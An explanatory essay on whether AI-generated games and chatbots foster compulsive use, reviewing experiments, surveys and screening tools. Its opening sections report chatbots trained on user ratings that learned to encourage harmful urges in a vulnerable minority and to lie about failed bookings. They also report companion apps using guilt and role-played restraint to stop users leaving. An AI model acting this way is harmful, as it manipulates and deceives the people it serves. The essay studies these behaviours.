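Chai's reward model scored replies based on the recent conversation and had no separate profile of the user. A model given more information about users can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

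In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Nearly all rated responsible advice highly, but 2% preferred encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% while still advising the others responsibly. It identified the 2% from background descriptions, some of which suggested that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held without such obvious hints.

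This follows from the formula for the adaptation loop, because a chatbot gets the most approval by giving each group what it rewards. If it gave everyone good advice, it would lose the approval of the 2%, and if it encouraged everyone, it would lose the approval of the other 98%. It can treat the groups differently without anyone instructing it to look for vulnerable people.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in another. With the filter, a booking assistant that had learned to lie when a booking failed stopped lying but learned to talk customers out of booking.

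Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users. A test that averages over ordinary users can easily miss harm to a small minority, and compulsive players are probably a small minority too.

The experiment shows that such targeting can emerge, but not how often it does in real products. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated susceptible users to reward harmful replies, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not make the chatbots significantly more harmful. An equivalent study of real people would have raised ethical problems.

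### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, so the company knows when they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond to a farewell. The study collected 200 replies from each app. Each farewell came after four exchanges in which GPT-4o played the user.

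Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer, and others tempted the user with a secret or a photo. In some role-play replies, the character physically stopped the user from leaving. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional pressure.

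The audit can't show why the chatbots behaved this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to the companies' financial incentives, but a character could also have learned clinging behaviour from romantic fiction in its training data. Chai had published its method for maximizing engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five. Training for engagement therefore doesn't necessarily produce many such farewells, though Chai may have changed its models in the meantime.

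De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. After a neutral reply, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. If the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Four other tactics, including guilt and role-played physical restraint, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

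Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished message, while other tactics made people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, even when the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

An extra minute and a half is far from compulsive use. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to continue. But the experiment comes closer to measuring loss of control than the game studies, because it recorded what people did after saying they would stop.

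De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with the unfinished message and found that the message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. A manipulative farewell may therefore not need a long relationship to be effective, but an app can use one only when the user says goodbye. Users did so in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, but in more than half of the conversations in some groups of the longest ones. The most engaged users may therefore give an app the most opportunities to use these farewells.

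Companies can't rely on customer complaints to find the problem. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated the app. Farewells that used guilt or physical restraint made people much more likely to say they would stop using it, but the unfinished message, which had kept people longest, did not.

### From replies to generated scenes

A game could apply Chai's method to scenes by generating several possible events and showing the one most likely to keep the player playing. Generating several options takes more computing power and can add delay. On Chai, an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. A game could reduce the computation by choosing among short written plans for the next scene and then generating only the chosen one.

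Players who help create a game's world may be easier to influence. Morgan and Ackerman, in *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, argue that people doing creative work with an AI model share unfinished ideas and look for approval, which gives the model's praise more weight. They present this as a hypothesis, without experiments, and call for research on text-to-image and text-to-video systems as well as chatbots. A fair test would compare people doing creative and routine tasks with the same model, since people who choose creative tools may already differ from other users.

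### Adaptation in the player's interest

Adaptation can also help people. In the puzzle game, players who had been stuck on a level played more when given easier boards, but brought in less extra revenue than the average player. At least some of the benefit may have been relief from frustration. A 2016 study reviewed by Li found that adaptive difficulty improved players' experience in exercise games, which people control by moving their bodies.

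Disabled players could benefit even more. Someone with a hand tremor may keep missing a narrow platform however long they practise, and a game could widen it without making them search through menus or disclose a disability. But telemetry alone doesn't show why a player is failing. Another person might miss the same platform 30 times and enjoy the challenge, so players need to be able to see the adjustment and switch it off.

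The tuning loop could also help players stop on time. Suppose a player has asked to finish by 11 p.m., and the game can end a chapter with either a cliffhanger or a quiet scene. From each ending's expected playing time, the company could subtract a penalty of 20 minutes times the chance that the player stays past 11.

| Ending | Expected minutes over two days | Chance of playing past 11 p.m. | Score after penalty |
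|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger | 50 | 60% | 38 |
| Quiet scene | 45 | 10% | 43 |

The penalty makes the game choose the quiet scene instead of the cliffhanger. Adding it is a small technical change, but the company that decides how large the penalty is also gives up five minutes of play.

The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained were already maximizing user approval, so the seemingly simpler solution of maximizing satisfaction instead of playing time may not work. Players who rate a session straight afterward may give a high score to the cliffhanger that kept them up until 2 a.m. Asking the next morning whether they were glad to have continued would be a better guide, though some players would ignore the question, and those who struggle most might be the least willing to answer.

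## Whether real-time generation adds a new route to compulsive use

Most of what people fear about generated games already exists in older products. Slot machines deliver results within seconds, and adaptive games adjust to the player. Feeds, the streams of posts or videos that social media apps select for each user, have no last item. A mechanism is therefore new only if gambling machines, loot boxes, feeds and adaptive games all lack it. Generation can only strengthen or weaken a mechanism that one of these products already has, so research on that product is the place to start.

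This test rules out some common claims. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, for example, describes personalization, immediate responses and continuous engagement as "uniquely" reinforcing dependence on generative AI. TikTok's feed has all three, so they are not unique to generative AI. They may still be more powerful in a generated world, but showing that would require measuring the difference.

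### The "digital heroin" argument

Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated* that real-time generation could produce content akin to "digital heroin". Their position paper, presented at the AI conference NeurIPS, draws on clinical observations of social media addiction and on dopamine research. The argument has five steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

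| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Generation takes only seconds, so a system can respond to the user almost at once | Strong, since world models already run in real time |
| Models will soon tailor their output to each user during use | Partial. Players can request changes to a world, and chatbots have ranked replies by predicted engagement, but no published test has adapted a generated world to a player's record |
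| Companies will use this to maximize engagement | Good for chatbots and conventional games, none for world models |
| Compulsive use will reach unprecedented levels | None. Most experiments on similar products measured longer use, not loss of control |
| Mental health, young people's development and social stability will suffer severely | None for generated worlds, and disputed for social media |

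The argument depends on the fourth step. Adaptive difficulty got people to play about ten more rounds of a puzzle game in a month, a far weaker effect than heroin's. Heroin also causes physical dependence, so the comparison conveys how worried Khraishi and colleagues are but doesn't support their prediction.

They call for government oversight like the controls on addictive substances, especially for minors. There would be a case for some oversight even if generated games turned out to be only as hard to stop as slot machines.

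Few AI researchers have studied the question. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found only two on addiction. Their keyword search may have missed some papers, and it did not cover the venues where psychologists usually publish.

### What people report about AI role-play

The closest evidence on compulsive use comes from text role-play with chatbots. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and April 2025. They used software to rank posts by how closely they matched terms such as "addiction", then checked the results by hand. Of the 794 posts and comments they collected, 334 described the writer's own addictive use.

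Three researchers coded the accounts for symptoms, the attractions that kept people coming back, and the design features involved. The largest group, with 125 accounts, was "escapist role-play", in which people became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters they had created with a chatbot. Another 86 accounts were about emotional attachment to a chatbot companion, and 13 were about asking a chatbot endless questions. The rest had no clear type.

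Of the 125 role-play accounts, 83 mentioned at least one symptom:

| Symptom | Accounts, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Role-play dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour | 55 (66%) |
| Conflict with other tasks or normal functioning | 28 (34%) |
| Inability to cut down | 19 (23%) |
| Distress when unable to use the chatbot | 14 (17%) |

The most common symptom is the least informative, because Charlton and Danforth found that it is also common among people who are simply enthusiastic. The other three symptoms are closer to compulsive use. One person described spending all day writing prompts and reading about their characters instead of doing schoolwork. Another eventually lost interest in everything except the chatbots.

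Shen and colleagues attribute the attraction to the "AI genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want, on any subject, with very little effort. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a release from the University of British Columbia, where Shen works, goes further and reports that this quality may be "fuelling" addiction. The users' accounts can't establish that it causes addiction. The researchers looked for people who said they were addicted, so they had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots without trouble. Nobody diagnosed the writers, and the study can't show how common the problem is. The team also took only the top three comments under each post, which favored highly visible ones.

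Even so, the accounts are evidence that some people lose control of their use of generated fiction that has no graphics, scores or prizes. They also point to a precedent outside the games industry, maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life. In 22 of the role-play accounts, the writer already struggled with it. A daydream is instant, free, endless and made for one person. For these writers, the chatbot seems to have made an old habit more vivid. A world model could make it more vivid still by adding pictures, sound and movement.

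### The dispute over a new disorder

According to Green's *The Compulsive Mind*, a 2025 paper in *Telematics and Informatics* proposed the name "generative AI addiction disorder" for a dependency that comes from relying too heavily on AI "as a creative extension of the self". On this view, people who prompt an AI model help make what they consume, unlike people who scroll through a feed.

Creating a game's content differs from playing through it, but that difference doesn't establish a separate disorder. People also create things in *Minecraft*, and doctors can diagnose gaming disorder in someone who can't stop building. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) proposes placing problematic use of generative AI within an existing category.

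In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. They found no such evidence for chatbots, and they warn of unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), which is alarmed in tone about chatbots, it is also far too early for new chatbot diagnoses.

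Shen and colleagues present their accounts as a reply to this criticism. The accounts describe conflict and failed attempts to stop, but they are anonymous and unverified. They make it hard to deny that the problem exists, but they don't show whether it is common or distinct enough to need its own diagnosis.

Surveys also don't settle whether real-time generation adds a new route to compulsive use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews at least seven questionnaires for measuring problematic chatbot use. Several adapt questions from smartphone or social media addiction scales, so treating their results as evidence of AI addiction is partly circular. If researchers replace "smartphone" with "AI" in a list of addiction symptoms, the answers will look like addiction whether or not AI use is a distinct problem.

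One of the larger studies in Vasiliu's review surveyed Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart. About 17% met its definition of AI dependence in the first survey and 24% in the second. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. Wanting escape or company helped explain the link, while wanting entertainment did not. This fits the view that some people use AI to cope with existing problems. If the same is true of games, generated worlds may pose more risk to unhappy players seeking escape than to people playing for entertainment.

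### Six candidates for a new mechanism

Generated games have six features that might encourage compulsive use. Most have close relatives in older products.

| Feature | Closest older example | What generation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds between wish and result | A slot machine result or the next video in a feed | The player can ask for almost anything |
| Content that never runs out | Feeds and slot machines | New places and stories as well as clips and spins |
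| Material made for one person | Feeds that select items for each user | Items that no catalogue contains |
| A prompt whose result varies in quality | Slot machines and loot boxes | Players can improve their chances through better wording |
| Characters that remember and respond | Scripted characters that recall a few choices | Open conversation and a shared history |
| No levels or endings | Slot machines, feeds and many online games | Very little |

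Real-time generation lets players ask for a particular result and get it quickly. A slot machine player can't ask for one, and someone building a castle in *Minecraft* may need a whole weekend. A generated castle appears after a one-sentence request, which leaves the player little time to lose interest or decide to go to bed. Speed seems to have a limited effect, though. Only two of the accounts in Shen's question-asking group blamed instant answers, and slowing down roulette reduced betting but not the time people spent gambling. Players may also care less about a castle that took no work.

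Real-time generation can supply endless content, but for most people feeds are already endless in practice. Someone who watches 15-second videos for two hours a day sees 480 a day, or about 175,000 a year, so a catalogue of a billion videos would last them about 5,700 years. For someone with tastes so narrow that only one video in a million appeals to them, the same catalogue holds 1,000 suitable videos, enough for about two days. Generation removes that limit, as well as the limit on stories, which take human writers months to produce and players a few evenings to finish.

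Shen and colleagues suggest that chatbots keep people engaged partly because they lack natural stopping points, such as the end of a chapter. Slot machines and feeds also lack them, so this is not a new route to compulsive use. A game world without levels may also give players no strong reason to continue, because they have no ending to aim for.

### Material made for one person

A generator can produce far more items than any catalogue holds, but its best item isn't necessarily far more appealing than the catalogue's best. A simple calculation shows why, though it is only an illustration and uses no data from real players.

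Suppose a player's liking for different scenes follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system knows the player's tastes perfectly and shows the best of *n* scenes. The expected appeal of that scene rises roughly as

√(2 ln *n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives slightly high values, so the table also shows a closer estimate.

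| Number of scenes | √(2 ln *n*) | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Going from a thousand scenes to a million adds about 1.6 standard deviations of appeal, but going from a million to a billion adds only 1.2. A feed with a billion videos therefore already has most of the benefit of quantity.

No real system predicts a player's tastes perfectly. If the correlation between predicted and actual appeal is *r*, the expected appeal of the chosen scene is *r* times the value in the last column. With a correlation of 0.3, the expected appeal is 1.5 for a million scenes and 1.8 for a billion. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 raises the figure for a million scenes to 2.9, a gain about four times as large as the gain from making the catalogue a thousand times larger.

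The case for a much stronger effect therefore depends on generated games collecting better information about their players than feeds do, and they might. A feed infers what someone wants from pauses and swipes. In a generated game, players type what they want, see the result and correct it, so the system learns their preferences more directly, even before it uses telemetry. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, part of a report on AI and human autonomy, calls such personalization a "force multiplier" for other design features, because a more detailed profile makes each of them work better. This argument is about the strength of the effect, which CFG doesn't measure in games.

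The bell curve also leaves out people with unusual tastes, who may gain most from real-time generation. It is based on the assumption that a large catalogue contains something close to what everyone wants, which isn't true for them. In Shen's study, one person who used chatbots for sexual role-play said that such a niche interaction was not available anywhere else. Others built characters around a particular celebrity, and one gave the chatbot the celebrity's voice. Customization came up in 22 of the 125 role-play accounts.

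Only generated items suited these users, so an average across all players would understate the difference generation made for them. This nearly meets the test for a new mechanism. But a commissioned writer could have supplied much the same material, slowly and for a fee, and many people with unusual tastes indulge them without losing control.

### The prompt as a draw

An AI model usually gives two different results when sent the same request twice, and one may be much better than the other. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes research that compares this uncertainty to that of a slot machine. Vasiliu adds that an almost satisfactory answer might work like a near miss. Both comparisons are theoretical, and nobody has shown that they explain why people keep prompting.

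If players compulsively retry prompts to get a better scene, the mechanism is one that slot machines already use, though two differences could weaken it. First, a near miss on a slot machine gives the player no information about the next spin, but a player can see from an almost perfect scene which words to change, so trying again may be sensible. Second, under a flat subscription, an extra attempt takes time but no extra money.

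A company could make the resemblance much closer by charging for each attempt. If a generation costs 20 cents and one in eight satisfies the player, a satisfying scene costs $1.60 on average, with no limit on what a player might spend to get one. The company would then earn more from a model whose scenes often fell slightly short.

The slot machine explanation also conflicts with Shen's genie. In the first, people keep going because they can't be sure of getting what they want, while in the second they keep going because they can be. Both could be true of different people or at different moments. But as models follow prompts more reliably, the appeal of uncertainty should weaken and the appeal of getting what one asks for should grow. Researchers could test this by giving people the same role-play app with either a more or a less reliable model.

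### Characters that remember and respond

Characters run by a language model are the strongest candidate for a new mechanism. Slot machines and loot boxes have no equivalent. A social media feed can show someone the same celebrity every day, but the celebrity doesn't reply. Characters in conventional games can respond to a player's earlier choices, such as sparing a villain, but only if a writer planned for it. A character run by a language model can discuss whatever the player brings up and refer back to last week's conversation, so the player may return for the relationship rather than the game.

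Companion chatbots had this feature first, so the evidence comes from them. Vasiliu reviews a study of 364 users in which emotional attachment to a chatbot was associated with technology addiction, but valuing it as a useful tool was not. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted with grief and anger. Their reaction shows how attached they were, but it doesn't establish addiction, because people also grieve for things they were never addicted to.

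Vasiliu also describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, which would be unremarkable for a keen gamer, but his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and excluded romantic themes. His condition improved over the next ten days. One patient's improvement over ten days is weak evidence, but the case suggests that the kind of relationship can matter more than whether a person uses AI at all.

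Companies can exploit users' attachment to characters directly. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI message warning people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". Such messages work only if the user cares about a character, and slot machines have no equivalent.

This mechanism hardly depends on world models. A character's memory can be a few pages of text, which a game can store for years even if its generated scenery becomes inconsistent after two minutes. A developer could put the same character into a conventional game. Real-time generation could deepen the attachment by adding a face, a voice and a place to meet, but the new risk would still come mainly from the language model.

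### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

Today's generated worlds may be less compelling than existing games because their scenery drifts and they lack stored state. A slot machine can absorb people in very short rounds, but its appeal doesn't depend on their caring about a place that may change, such as a house in a generated world.

A related problem is that generated games can have weak rules. In a conventional game, a rare sword is valuable because it is hard to get. If a player can type "give me the sword", getting it is no longer an achievement. The control that makes a generated world easy to enjoy can also remove suspense. But one person in Shen's study was drawn to a perfect fantasy world precisely because they controlled everything in it. Weak rules may therefore bore players who want a challenge without driving away those who want refuge.

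Players could also get bored as the novelty fades, since a model that can generate anything may still produce scenes that feel alike. Shen and colleagues found that people more often broadened their use of chatbots, by opening more conversations or using them for new purposes, than needed more and more time with them. This could mean that the habit was spreading into the rest of their lives, or that they got bored and looked for something new.

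Recovery stories suggest that other activities can replace real-time generation. In 18 of the 19 role-play accounts that mentioned switching to hobbies or to similar activities without AI, such as writing stories, drawing or ordinary gaming, the person found it helpful. Across all types of use, 13 people found simply trying to stop helpful and 15 did not. People who recovered may have been more likely to post about what worked, but if writing stories can satisfy the same need, the attraction lies partly in the fiction.

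Computing costs give companies a reason to limit play, at least for now. Suppose an hour of generated play costs a company $2, an invented figure. A subscriber who plays four hours a day would cost $240 a month, nearly as much as Google charged for its Ultra plan in February. Under a flat fee, the heaviest players are the least profitable, whereas a social media company earns more when people stay longer. This reason to limit play disappears if computing gets much cheaper, or if a company sells playing time by the minute or shows advertisements.

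### An experiment that could decide it

To find out whether generation itself makes a difference, researchers could randomly assign adults to versions of the same game and follow them for six months. All versions would have the same theme, price and controls, and the same software would draw the pictures, so that better graphics in one version couldn't explain the result. Only the source of the scenes, characters and events would differ:

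- In the fixed version, everyone gets the same material in the same order.
- In the adaptive version, the system chooses from a large stock of prepared material, using each player's record.
- In the generated version, an AI model creates new material during play, using the same kind of record and the same engagement objective as the adaptive version.
- In a control version, the model also creates new material, but bases it on another player's record.

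The fourth group separates the effect of fresh material from the effect of material made for that player.

Before each session, players would say when they wanted to stop, and the game would record whether they did. Every month, researchers would ask about failed attempts to cut down and about harm to sleep, work and relationships. Total playing time would be a secondary result.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
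|---|---|
| Players lose control equally often in all four groups | Neither adaptation nor generation has a large effect |
| The adaptive and generated versions are equally worse than the fixed one | Adaptation causes the problem, and generation adds little |
| Both generated versions are equally worse than the adaptive one | Fresh material matters, whoever it was made for |
| Only the version generated from the player's own record is worse than the adaptive one | Material made for one person matters |

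If the generated version proved harder to stop, a second experiment could remove one feature at a time, starting with the characters' memory.

The experiment would have to be large because compulsive use is probably uncommon. Suppose 3% of players develop it in one version and 5% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to complete the trial. If 30% dropped out, they would have to recruit about 2,150 per group, or 8,600 across four groups. Comparing every pair of groups would require more people. Researchers should also let an independent committee stop the trial early and exclude people with a history of gambling or gaming disorder, although excluding them would leave out some of the players most at risk.

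Few universities could build four versions of a good game and recruit that many players, but a games company could do it easily. The publisher that tested adaptive difficulty in its puzzle game enrolled far more people in under two months.

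## Which measurements indicate harm

Psychologists usually rely on questionnaires to detect harm from games, while companies have telemetry. Each misses much of what defines compulsive use, so a good test of a generated game would combine them.

### Screening questionnaires

The Gaming Disorder Test has four items, one for each main part of the World Health Organization's diagnosis. *The Gaming Disorder Test and Gaming Disorder Scale for Adolescents* quotes one of them: "I have continued gaming despite the occurrence of negative consequences." People rate how often each item applied to them over the past 12 months, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* uses the standard cut-off, which requires "often" or "very often" on all four items.

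The IGDT-10 follows the American Psychiatric Association's nine proposed criteria. Its questions include "Have you ever unsuccessfully tried to reduce the time spent on gaming?" Each answer of "often" scores one point, except that two of the ten questions share a single point, and a total of five or more is a positive result, according to *Investigating the Effectiveness of a Virtual-Reality-Based Mindfulness Intervention on Internet Gaming Disorder*.

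The choice of criteria can change the result for the same person. *Red Box, Green Box* scored one set of IGDT-10 answers in two ways. The American method required any five criteria, while the WHO method used only the questions on loss of control, abandoned activities, continuation despite harm, and damage to relationships, school or work. A player would score five points by the American method and none by the WHO's if their only symptoms were often thinking about a game, wanting more time with it, feeling restless without it, using it to escape a low mood and hiding how much they play.

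The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions about the past year, such as whether someone bet more than they could afford, tried to win back losses or borrowed money to gamble. Each answer scores 0 to 3. *Affected Other Prevalence and Profiles* gives the thresholds as a total of 8 or more for problem gambling and 3 to 7 for moderate risk. In *Adult Gambling Problems and Histories of Mental Health and Substance Use*, 90% of an Australian group in their early thirties scored 0 and fewer than 1% scored 8 or more. The index suits games that sell random prizes, but someone who loses sleep every night to a game with a flat monthly fee could truthfully answer "never" to every question about money.

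Estimates of how many people have gaming disorder depend partly on the questionnaire used. One meta-analysis put the worldwide figure at 1.96%, according to *The relationship between game genre, monetization strategy and symptoms of gaming disorder* (André, Bore and colleagues, 2024). Another, covering 17 countries, put it at 3.05%, but the studies behind that figure used different tools, some of them unrelated to the WHO criteria (*Reliability generalization Meta-Analysis and psychometric review of the Gaming Disorder test (GDT)*).

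### Why most positive results can be wrong

Suppose 2% of a game's 10,000 players have gaming disorder. A questionnaire detects 80% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the other players (its specificity).

| | Has the disorder | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens positive | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Screens negative | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 positive results, about one in four, are correct. False positives outnumber true positives mainly because there are so many more healthy players, and 5% of 9,800 (490) is far more than 80% of 200 (160).

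If the true prevalence were 2%, a survey that treated every positive result as a case would report 6.5%. It would also understate change. If a new feature doubled the true prevalence to 4%, the reported figure would rise only to 8%.

A positive result on a screening questionnaire is less likely to be correct when the problem is rare. *Early detection of problematic internet use among university students* tested a questionnaire that had a sensitivity of 98.6% and a specificity of 80.3%. About a quarter of the students in that sample had the problem, and 63% of positive results were correct. At a prevalence of 2%, about 9% would be correct.

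A questionnaire's accuracy can also vary between groups. *Clarification of the Cut-off Score for Nine-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short Form* used interviews with 131 people in clinical settings to set a cut-off, and found a specificity of 91.9%. At that rate, about 8% of healthy people should screen positive. Yet applying the cut-off to 3,742 university students gave a prevalence of only 2.9%, so the false-positive rate must have been lower among the students than in the clinical sample.

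Clinicians interview people who screen positive. A games company could do the same with a sample of its players, but it should not restrict or label anyone because of a questionnaire alone.

### What playing time shows

People remember their playing time badly, a weakness of questionnaires that telemetry avoids. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) compared players' estimates with company logs for two games. The logs explained only about 15% of the variation in the estimates.

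The same study used the logs to test whether people who played more felt worse. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed players of seven games three times, two weeks apart, to see whether changes in playing time came before changes in wellbeing. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) covered 150 Nintendo games instead of one game per player.

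| Study | Players | Extra play | Associated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes and colleagues | 468 and 2,537, one group per game | 10 hours over two weeks | Wellbeing 0.10 and 0.06 standard deviations higher |
| Vuorre and colleagues | 38,935 | 1 hour a day | Mood 0.03 points higher on a 13-point scale, life satisfaction 0.04 lower on an 11-point scale |
| Ballou and colleagues | 703 | 1 hour a day | Mental wellbeing 0.08 points higher on a 5-point scale |

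Only the differences in the first row were statistically significant, and they were tiny. Vuorre's team calculated that the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice a change in mood. The Nintendo sample was too small to rule out an effect that mattered.

These averages are good evidence that an extra hour does little to a typical player, but much weaker evidence about the few who can't stop. If an extra hour a day raised wellbeing by 0.02 points for 98% of players and lowered it by a full point for the other 2%, the average change would be almost zero despite the large drop for that 2%.

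The studies may also have missed many of the players most at risk. At most 3% of the people the companies invited to the seven-game study took part, and those who dropped out were less satisfied with their lives. More than half of the Nintendo sample had no recorded play in the two weeks before the survey. Vuorre's team also removed sessions longer than ten hours, because they can result from logging errors. Removing them is sensible for estimating an average, but it may also remove real binges, which a study of compulsive use would need to keep.

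Hours of play indicate little about harm, partly because an evening of play can replace very different things. Ballou told PsyPost that gaming mostly replaces similar activities, such as watching a series, and matters in the rarer cases where it regularly replaces sleep, work or relationships. The study of China's playing-time limits measured only hours, so even a large fall in playing time would not have shown that fewer children had trouble stopping.

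Players' own judgement of how gaming fits into their lives is more informative than playing time. In the Nintendo study, players rated whether gaming supported or interfered with their work, social life, mood and daily routines. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with a wellbeing score about 0.24 points higher, regardless of playing time. Low wellbeing could also be the cause of low ratings, since unhappy people may judge all their habits more harshly.

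What people do in a game may matter too. *Not all play is equal* (Hakman, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2026) sorted 412 players of an online shooter by their telemetry and found that those who explored reported greater wellbeing than those who mainly competed. Here too, people who already felt better may have preferred exploring.

### Displacement and late-night play

Players' answers to a direct question about what gaming replaced are hard to interpret. In *All BANG, little buck*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2026) sent daily surveys to 555 American players for 30 days and asked what they would most likely have done if they had not played. In 40.2% of 14,041 answers, players named something important, such as sleep, exercise, work or seeing friends.

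On those days, people rated how free, capable and connected to others they felt in their lives only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale. The question was hypothetical, and someone who answers "sleep" may only have gone to bed half an hour later. Asking whether players dropped something they had planned to do would probably separate harmless swaps from real losses.

Late-night play is a common warning sign, and the European Commission cited minors' night-time use in its case against TikTok. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) tested this sign with logs from 1,578 British and American adults. Every extra ten minutes of average daily play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. raised the chance of reporting poor sleep quality by about 0.9 percentage points. But people who played about 36 minutes more each night slept nearly as long as others, and any true difference was less than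 seven minutes.

For adults, a log of night play is a poor substitute for asking how they slept, since people who play late may also get up later. The result relies on self-reported sleep and doesn't apply to teenagers, who have to be at school in the morning.

### What gambling operators look for

Online gambling companies began searching their telemetry for signs of harm before games companies did. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes nine markers that several large British operators helped to develop, including more frequent deposits, failed deposits and late-night gambling. One warning sign is a deposit 2.5 times the player's average over the past six months. Each marker scores 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more leads to some form of intervention.

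On an average day, fewer than 1% of customers at one betting site reached the threshold score on the markers. The highest scores often belonged to customers in the top 1% by number of bets or money staked, so the markers partly measure heavy gambling.

Chasing losses can be hard to define in data. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) proposes five measures. Three cover chasing within a session, between sessions and between days. The other two count how often a player empties the account and how often a player deposits repeatedly in one session.

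In one study, Auer and Griffiths compared account data from 1,287 online casino players with their answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Problem gamblers emptied their accounts more often, deposited more often per session and lost more money per session. Auer and Griffiths report that their model identified problem gamblers with high accuracy. However, the players had found the questionnaire in the casino's "Responsible Gaming" section, so many may already have been worried about their gambling.

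An earlier model did much worse. Its area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, was between 0.58 and 0.657. This means it would give a random problem gambler a higher risk score than a random other player about 58% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Other researchers predict self-exclusion, in which players block themselves from a site. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, studied 25,720 gamblers in six countries, of whom 414 later excluded themselves. The best predictors included changes to self-imposed limits, earlier self-exclusions, repeated deposits in a session and the use of several payment methods. Cancelled withdrawals, where a player asks for winnings and then gambles with them instead, predicted self-exclusion only in Spain. In five of the six countries, amounts of money did not improve the predictions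 once the model included the other information.

A strong predictor of self-exclusion can still miss nearly all the people who go on to exclude themselves. People who had excluded themselves in the previous 30 days were about eight times as likely as others to do so again, but they made up only 26 of the 414 people who excluded themselves.

Self-exclusion is also a weak measure of harm. In *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) found that half of 7,732 customers who had blocked themselves for six months had held an account for less than a week. Many people with gambling problems never exclude themselves. One company's telemetry can't show whether a player gambles elsewhere, has borrowed money or can afford the losses.

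Hopfgartner's study found that attempts at control were more informative than monetary measures, which is its most useful lesson for games. Repeatedly setting and removing a time limit is a stronger sign of harm than a long session.

### Measures of reliance on chatbots

Chatbot companies can measure users' attachment as well as the time they spend. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's software searched more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection for the chatbot, and the company surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

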